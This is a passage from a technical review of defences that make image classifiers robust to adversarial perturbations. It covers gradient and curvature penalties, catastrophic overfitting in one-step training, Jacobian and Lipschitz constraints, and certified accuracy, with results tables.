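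The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. The input gradient looks like noise on ordinary networks but follows the outlines of objects on robust ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin Transformer with a term that encourages alignment between the gradient of a likely class's logit and the edges in the image, regardless of the gradient's size. This network had 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 60% of the figure for adversarial training. They take this as evidence that the gradient's direction itself contributes to robustness, though training may also have made the gradient smaller. Training did not converge when they aligned the gradient of the loss instead. It converged when they aligned the absolute values of the logit's gradient, but the network was not robust.

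### Checks for gradient masking

A defence that shrinks gradients may only be hiding them from the attacker, so a single run of AutoAttack is not enough to support the 51.58% accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore ran a published list of checks. Accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD run directly on the penalised network, and 63.59% when the examples were made on the adversarially trained network and transferred. The direct attack was stronger, as expected if the gradients are not hidden. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by 0.02%, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08%. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

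AutoAttack's scale-free loss and random search also guard fairly well against gradient masking caused by very confident predictions. However, the evaluation lacks an attack designed for this particular defence. When addressing adaptive attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point to AutoAttack, which is strong but fixed.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is consistent with the ImageNet result. Under AutoAttack, the penalised network had 39.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 42.05%. These figures were lower than under PGD by similar amounts, 7.1 points for the penalised network and 6.8 for the other, whereas masking would normally make the penalised network's drop larger. The comparison favours the penalty a little, however, because the adversarially trained network was probably not a strong example of the method. Its clean accuracy was only 69.81%, well below the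 83.67% of Finlay and Oberman's.

Measurements of the loss surface explain the remaining gap to adversarial training. The two Swin Transformers have nearly identical average gradients and curvature at the clean images. Along the direction of an attack, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster and its loss ends up higher, as one would expect from a penalty that acts only at the clean image. Applying the penalty at other points helps only slightly. A short further round of training with the penalty at adversarial inputs took the adversarially trained network from 56.12% to 56.49%. The penalty also flattens the loss around many images that the network misclassifies anyway, which has no benefit, whereas the adversarially trained network mostly keeps large gradients there.

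### Features that the penalty may leave in place

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object to gradient penalties on different grounds. Their concern is with features of the image that influence the prediction inconsistently, helping one class and disturbing another. They consider a penalty on $\nabla_x z_i$, the gradient of the logit for the labelled class $i$. Such a penalty steadies that one logit and places no limit on the others, so a feature can have little effect on the score for class $i$ and still move the score for class $j$ a long way. They propose to penalise

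$$\nabla_x \log\sum_i e^{z_i} = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

instead, a sum over all classes weighted by their probabilities.

The objection does not directly apply to the methods described so far, because they penalise the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $\sum_i p_i\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$, which already includes every class. A narrower form of the objection still holds when the network is very confident, because the other classes then contribute little to the loss gradient and the penalty barely constrains their logits. The proposed replacement has a similar weakness, since the weighted sum approaches $\nabla_x z_y$, the single-class gradient that Yang and colleagues criticise, as $p_y$ approaches 1.

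Their experiments are suggestive but limited. In one, they attached a meaningless block to each MNIST digit and measured how much the network's output depended on the block. The score was 3.657 after ordinary training, 3.461 with an input-gradient penalty, 2.313 with PGD adversarial training and 2.259 with their own penalty. Yet the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack from zero to 21.14%, while adversarial training reached 28.05% and their method 29.36%. A network can evidently become harder to attack while still using an irrelevant part of the image almost as much as before. The attack was 20-step PGD, not AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are less reliable than those for ImageNet.

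The input-gradient penalty gave mixed results on photographs. In one set of celebrity portraits, most people with blond hair are women, so networks tend to misclassify blond men. There, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group the network classifies least well) from 49.90% to 82.66%, close to the 85.62% reached by the paper's own method. On images of birds with misleading backgrounds, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%.

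## Penalising the curvature of the loss around the input

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training image. Suppose the loss depends on a single input value and, at the training point, has zero gradient and a second derivative of 400. The gradient penalty is already zero, so training cannot reduce it further. But moving the input by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 400 × 0.1² = 2, which is enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 90% to 12%.

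With slope $g$, second derivative $\nu$ and a rise of $c$ needed to change the answer, the smallest successful change $r$ solves $gr + \tfrac12\nu r^2 = c$:

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\nu c}-g}{\nu}.$$

For $g = 10$, $\nu = 400$ and $c = 2$, this gives 0.078. Removing the slope would increase it only to 0.1, while removing the curvature instead would increase it to 0.2. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) extended this to many dimensions. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the same expression is a lower bound on the ℓ2 length of the smallest successful perturbation, where $g$ is the length of the gradient and $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input.

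Penalising curvature is consistent with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A linear loss is dangerous only when it is steep, and at any given slope, upward curvature lets an attacker raise the loss further.

### CURE: comparing gradients at two points

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on adversarial examples, the Hessian's eigenvalues shrank sharply. They designed a penalty, CURE, that lowers curvature directly, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it.

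The Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so CURE estimates its effect along a single direction $z$ from two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

One direction goes a long way because only a few eigenvalues are large, and the loss gradient points roughly towards the largest. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. CURE therefore takes the sign of the gradient, scales it to length 1 to get $z$, and adds the penalty

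$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

In a ReLU network, the step $h$ must be finite to cross the kinks in the loss. CURE needs a perturbed copy of each image for the second gradient, but it computes the classification loss only on clean images.

After 20 epochs of CURE, a pre-trained ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) had 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this "on par with adversarial training", a generous description given gaps of four to seven points. The penalty takes two backward passes, whereas they estimated that a strong training attack takes around ten. They found little sign of gradient masking. Using 100 PGD steps lowered the wider network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a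 gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested the published CURE model with an attack that targets every wrong class in turn, and measured 37.57% accuracy, lower than previously reported. Their own version of CURE, with a smooth activation and a better learning-rate schedule, reached 45.43%, while adversarial training in the same set-up reached 48.79%.

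### LLR: penalising the worst departure from linearity

CURE checks one direction at one distance. The local linearity regulariser, LLR, which Qin and colleagues proposed, searches the whole permitted region for the point where the linear approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.1, γ is 2. No perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, so LLR penalises both parts. Training starts from a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps to increase the departure from linearity. If $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation it finds, the objective is

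$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\hat\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

Like CURE, LLR uses perturbed inputs but computes the classification loss on clean ones. LLR still has an inner search, as adversarial training does, so it saves time only if that search can be short.

On ImageNet, a 152-layer network trained using LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy at 4/255, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7%. LLR also had higher clean accuracy, at 72.7% against 69.2%, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36 on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The 47.0% was a record in 2019, but the adversarially trained Swin Transformer of 2024 has since reached 56.12% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, accuracy was about 6% with both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

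The ImageNet test covered 1,000 images and omitted the attack that targets every wrong class, which would have taken days. The omission probably did not favour LLR, because LLR held up better under the stronger attack on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, adversarial training was slightly more accurate than LLR under the weaker attack (55.26% against 54.95%), but its accuracy fell to 49.79% under the stronger one, while LLR's fell only to 52.81%. However, LLR needed 15 search steps on the CIFAR-10 network, which removes most of its saving in computation. On a smaller network, accuracy was 44.50% with two steps and 1.60% with one.

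### Catastrophic overfitting

In the same study, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps ended at 0% robust accuracy. This failure, which Wong and others named catastrophic overfitting, can happen within a single epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

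FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, but one-step training does not penalise curvature in the loss. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, showed the effect of this curvature by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the distortion starts before the collapse, when a few training perturbations already lower the loss they are supposed to raise.

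Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can fail this way. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained such a network, one filter became an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. A little noise then switched on nearly half of that filter's ReLU units, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero restored most of the local linearity. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to a single filter.

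Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it extended the usable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. They argued that the random start works mainly by shortening the average perturbation. When they stopped training before the collapse, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy at 8/255, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Teymourian and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations, and they vary the step length during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had tested a similar idea by restricting PGD training to the corners of the permitted region, which did no harm. But PGD searches for a damaging corner, so this experiment is little evidence of whether variety helps a one-step attack.

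### GradAlign: keeping the gradients parallel

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the budget. It adds the penalty

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

to the loss on FGSM examples. The cosine is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse described above, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Keeping it high keeps the one-step attack accurate, so training continues to see damaging examples.

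Unlike CURE, GradAlign does not depend on the gradient's length. A steep linear loss has perfectly aligned gradients and is easy to attack, so alignment alone should not make a network robust. Consistent with this, GradAlign brought no significant gain in the experiments when the classification loss did not include FGSM examples.

GradAlign prevented the collapse of FGSM training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training alone ended with 0.02% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and adding GradAlign raised this to 47.58%. Ten-step adversarial training reached 50.04%, with similar clean accuracy. A well-tuned two-step version, which also takes less compute than ten-step training, reached 48.43%, slightly above GradAlign. At 16/255, GradAlign did much better than two-step training, which was unstable and averaged 9.92%. GradAlign reached 28.88% and ten-step training 33.24%. Under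 AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also added other penalties to FGSM training. At 8/255, CURE and a penalty on the size of the gradient each prevented the collapse. At 16/255, the gradient penalty gave an unstable 13.64%, CURE 25.38% and GradAlign 28.88%. Penalising the gradient at the image evidently helps less as the permitted region grows.

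On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign gave no further benefit. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw a collapse there, but with a different architecture and a much longer training run.

GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training with GradAlign took 3.02 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for ten-step adversarial training, and produced a less robust network.

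### ELLE: checking linearity with three loss values

The expensive part of these penalties is differentiating a gradient. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid it by using only values of the loss. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a third point between them, $x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$. If the loss is linear, its value at $x_c$ is the weighted average of the other two, so the penalty is

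$$\big(L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big)^2 .$$

For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the brackets is approximately $-\tfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}(x_a-x_b)^\top H(x_a-x_b)$, which measures the curvature along the line between the two points. In the one-dimensional example, the loss at both −0.1 and 0.1 is 2 higher than at the midpoint, so the penalty is 4. Training adds this term to the loss on FGSM examples. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, switches the penalty on when the error becomes unusually large and then gradually reduces it.

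Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the methods as forms of one-step training on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Clean, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.02 | 42.18 | 42.81 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 | 43.60 | 52.49 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
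| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

ELLE took less than half as long as the earlier penalties and gave about the same robustness. At 16/255, it also kept much more clean accuracy, while GradAlign's results varied widely between runs. None of the penalties came within six points of ten-step adversarial training at that budget, so preventing the collapse does not make training on a one-step attack as effective as training on a longer one.

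Adding noise is a simpler alternative to ELLE. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reported that noise on the training images could replace the alignment penalty. In You and Lee's comparison at 8/255, N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the FGSM step, reached 45.17% accuracy under AutoAttack in 0.58 hours, while ELLE-A reached 43.52% in 0.97 hours. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM can still collapse at larger perturbation budgets. At 12/255, adding ELLE raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35%.

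Some newer methods drop the penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the training attack to how concentrated the gradient is. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, this method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Without those additions, training takes only 2% more computation than with FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues keep gradient alignment as a warning signal, comparing two gradients that one-step training already computes. In one run, this signal began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

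### A quadratic upper bound on the adversarial loss

You and Lee leave the training attack alone and replace the loss on its examples. Write $\Delta z = z(x+\delta)-z(x)$ for the change in the logits, $p$ for the clean probabilities and $e_y$ for the vector with a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. As a function of the logits, cross-entropy has a Hessian whose largest eigenvalue never exceeds ½, whatever the network, so

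$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\Delta z^\top(p-e_y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta z\|_2^2 .$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, the second limits the first-order rise in the loss, and the third limits any change in the logits, harmful or not. The method therefore needs perturbed examples, and it constrains the outputs more directly than it does the curvature at the input. However, You and Lee found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was lower.

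The bound can be quite loose. Suppose there are two classes with a logit gap of 4, and a perturbation lowers the correct logit by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5. The answer is still correct and the adversarial loss is 0.31, but the bound is 1.20, almost all of it from the third term. Penalising answers that stay correct under perturbation may explain why clean accuracy usually falls. You and Lee measured the following results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Each pair gives the result without and with the bound.

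| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32 → 71.13 | 43.34 → 38.48 | 0.86 → 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 → 80.76 | 45.17 → 47.00 | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 82.93 → 79.75 | 45.75 → 47.33 | 3.02 → 3.27 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14 → 77.60 | 43.52 → 45.51 | 0.97 → 1.21 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 81.53 → 80.24 | 48.33 → 49.91 | 2.34 → 2.64 |

N-FGSM with the bound comes within 1.4 points of ordinary ten-step adversarial training in less than a third of the time. With a random start, however, the bound reduces both accuracies, which You and Lee attribute to poor training examples. Gradually returning to the ordinary adversarial loss during training recovers some clean accuracy. With ten-step training, this version raises clean accuracy to 82.78% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.02%.

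The gains are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. The bound added 3.1 points to GradAlign under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but only 1.6 under AutoAttack. For another one-step method, which starts its attack from perturbations shared across images, the bound added 0.9 points under PGD and 0.01 under AutoAttack. Part of the improvement therefore seems to be specific to PGD and does not reflect greater robustness.

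## Limiting how far the layers amplify a change

A small change to an image reaches the logits through every layer in turn. Suppose that layer $k$ can stretch the distance between two of its inputs by at most a factor $L_k$, its Lipschitz constant. The first layer turns a change of length $\|\delta\|$ into one of length at most $L_1\|\delta\|$, the second stretches the result by at most $L_2$, and so on. For a network with $m$ layers,

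$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\| \;\le\; L_1 L_2\cdots L_m\,\|\delta\| .$$

The product of the layers' constants can be large even when each constant is modest. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each allow a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a change of length 0.5 at the input could become one of length 29 at the logits. If each constant were 1, the change could not grow. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Szegedy and others calculated such bounds in one of the first papers on adversarial examples and found them very large.

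Under the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. This is the matrix's largest singular value, and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it never amplifies a change. A defender can either penalise the amplification measured at the training images or constrain each layer's weights to bound it for every input.

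### Penalising the Jacobian

The Jacobian $J(x)$ describes the amplification near one image. By the chain rule it is a product over the layers, such as $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$ for three layers, so its spectral norm cannot exceed the product of the layers' norms. The Jacobian's norm is often much smaller than this product, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. A penalty on the Jacobian therefore lets one layer amplify a change as long as the others compensate.

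Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2=\sum_k \|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient gap between two classes is never larger than $\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F$. Putting this into the first-order estimate of the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation gives a lower bound on the estimate,

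$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

A penalty on the gradient of the loss can fade when the network becomes confident. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits does not fade in this way, because that Jacobian does not depend on the probabilities. However, the network can reduce the Jacobian penalty by shrinking all the logits by a common factor, which leaves every decision unchanged. Only the cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking, because it decreases as the correct class's logit rises further above the others.

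An earlier penalty by Hein and Andriushchenko, called cross-Lipschitz regularisation, acts on the gradient gaps themselves. With $C$ classes, the two are closely related:

$$\sum_{j,k}\|\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_j\|_2^2 \;=\; 2C\,\|J(x)\|_F^2-2\,\Big\|\sum_k\nabla_x z_k\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The cross-Lipschitz penalty ignores any gradient component that all the logits share, which cannot change the decision, while the Frobenius penalty shrinks this component too. Jakubovitz and Giryes say their Frobenius penalty takes less computation because it needs $C$ gradients instead of $C(C-1)/2$ differences. The identity removes most of this advantage because it allows either penalty to be computed from the same $C$ gradients.

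Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. They measured robustness mainly with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps to the nearest one until the network's answer changes. The table gives the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the length of the image.

| Training | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST DeepFool (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 DeepFool (%) |
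|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

The Jacobian penalty also did best under FGSM. Under the saliency map attack, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Penalising the Jacobian of the last or second-last hidden layer instead of the whole network generally made the networks less robust.

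These tests are weak. A better attack than DeepFool may find a shorter perturbation, and the adversarial training barely changed the result on CIFAR-10, so it can't have been a strong example of the method. The MNIST measurements also suggest that training reduced the penalty partly by shrinking the logit gaps, as described above. The average Frobenius norm fell from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the DeepFool distance grew only by a factor of 1.7. If the logit gaps had stayed the same, the first-order estimate would have grown far more.

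A more recent version, in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* by Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), penalises the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the largest ℓ2 length of any row. Their Jacobian has one row for each input value and one column for each class, so the norm measures how strongly the logits respond to the input value that affects them most.

The Jacobian of a CIFAR-100 network (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes) would be a 3,072 × 100 matrix, and computing it in full at every training step would be too expensive. Tsyganov and colleagues estimate the row lengths from products with random vectors. If every entry of $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then

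$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_i\,(JJ^\top X)_i\big]=(JJ^\top)_{ii}=\|J_i\|_2^2 ,$$

because the terms that involve two different entries of $X$ average to zero. The algorithm averages a few such samples, picks the row with the largest estimate and computes the length of that row exactly. In training it uses five products with the Jacobian, each about as expensive as a backward pass. With so few samples it will often miss the largest row. On random test matrices with a clear winner, the estimate became reliable only after about 400 products. In practice, then, the penalty probably falls on one influential input value at a time, and not always the most influential.

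Tsyganov and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and attacked it with two PGD steps at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. On TinyImageNet, it was 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. The ranking is plausible, but the gains are small, the budget is a quarter of the usual 8/255, and two steps make a very weak attack. The two-to-infinity norm is also an odd choice against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change all the input values at once. It limits the effect of the most influential value, which suits an attacker with an ℓ1 budget under Finlay and colleagues' rule that a penalty should match the attacker's norm.

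### Parseval networks

A penalty on the Jacobian does nothing for images outside the training set except by generalisation. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, whatever the input. They did so by pushing the weight matrices towards orthogonality. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and all its singular values are 1. (The name comes from Parseval tight frames, which extend the idea to matrices that are not square.)

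The regulariser for a weight matrix $W$ is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W-I\|^2$. Minimising it fully after every training step would take too long, so training alternates an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss with a single small correction:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

The correction leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$, moving it toward 1. With the β of 0.0003 that Cisse and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one correction reduces a singular value of 1.5 only to 1.4994, but training applies tens of thousands of corrections. For large fully connected layers, each correction used a random 30% of the rows to save time.

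A one-dimensional convolution with a filter of width 3 uses each input value in up to three positions, so it can increase the length of a change by a factor of $\sqrt3$ even if the filter's weight matrix is orthogonal. Parseval networks compensate by dividing the convolution's output by $\sqrt3$.

Residual networks add a layer's output to its input. If each has a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks can amplify a change by a factor of 1,024. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average. Training learns the weights and, after each step, projects them onto non-negative values that add up to 1. Only ordinary weight decay limits the final layer, so the constant of the whole network is not fixed at 1.

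The singular values ended up close to 1 in the fully connected networks that Cisse and colleagues inspected. They then tested 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. The table gives accuracy for perturbations with norms of about 0.3%, 1% and 2.2% of the image's norm (converted from signal-to-noise ratios).

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean (%) | FGSM, 0.3% | FGSM, 1% | FGSM, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
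| Undefended | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| One-step adversarial training | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| Parseval and one-step adversarial training | 96.08 | 92.51 | 86.89 | 84.53 |

The Parseval constraint raised clean accuracy slightly and accuracy under attack by two to five points. It did better than adversarial training against the smallest perturbations. Against the two larger sizes, adversarial training was clearly better, and adding the constraint to it made almost no difference. The attack was mild, since an undefended network kept 67% of its accuracy under the largest perturbation. It was also an ℓ∞ attack, while the constraint limits ℓ2 lengths.

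### Layers with a constant of exactly 1

Later work made the orthogonality constraint exact, because nearly orthogonal layers are not enough for a proof. If each of 28 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 3.9.

The usual method is to train unconstrained parameters θ and pass them through a formula that always returns an admissible weight matrix. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and others introduced, divides a matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. This limits the stretching but not the shrinking. If another singular value is 0.2 after the division, then ten such layers can reduce a useful signal in that direction ten-million-fold, and the logit gap shrinks with it. Orthogonal layers avoid the loss. One way to build them is the Cayley transform,

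$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^\top ,$$

which is orthogonal for every choice of θ. For convolutions, Trockman and Kolter applied it after a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the optimiser, instead of a formula, to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. The matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by $\exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta^\top=-\Delta$. This exponential is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation, so a step turns the weights without stretching them. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

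LipNeXt does not use ordinary convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that, when an image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel filter preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel in the four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

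The activation function also matters, because ReLU erases changes to values it sets to zero. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

### From the logit gap to a certificate

Write Λ for a Lipschitz constant of the logits in the ℓ2 norm. The logit gap $z_y-z_j$ is the product of the logit vector with $e_y-e_j$, a vector that has a 1 for class $y$, a −1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation δ changes the gap by at most

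$$\|e_y-e_j\|_2\,\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\Lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The answer therefore cannot change while

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{\sqrt2\,\Lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which takes one forward pass to compute. With a logit gap of 2, the radius is 1.41 if Λ is 1 and about 0.025 if Λ is 58.

Constraining the network is harder than the comparison suggests. Dividing the final weights by 58 reduces Λ from 58 to 1, but it also reduces the logit gap from 2 to 0.035, so the radius stays the same. More generally, suppose that the nearest image of class $j$ lies at distance $D$ from the input and the network classifies it correctly. The gap must be below zero at that image, so it cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,\Lambda D$ at the input. A constrained network therefore has small gaps. Brau and colleagues plot the surroundings of one CIFAR-10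 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2 at the image, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

Training must therefore aim for wide gaps between the correct class's logit and the others, as well as correct answers. A common method subtracts $\sqrt2\,\Lambda\varepsilon$ from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy loss, so that this logit must exceed the others by the margin needed for the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. For $\Lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the amount subtracted is about 0.2.

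The proof also depends on the software. Many programs estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, Λ is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt trains in low precision, so its guarantee depends on how far rounding moves the weights from exact orthogonality.

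### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks, including BRONet, which Lai and others published in 2025. All budgets in the table are ℓ2 lengths, so 36/255 limits the length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
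|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

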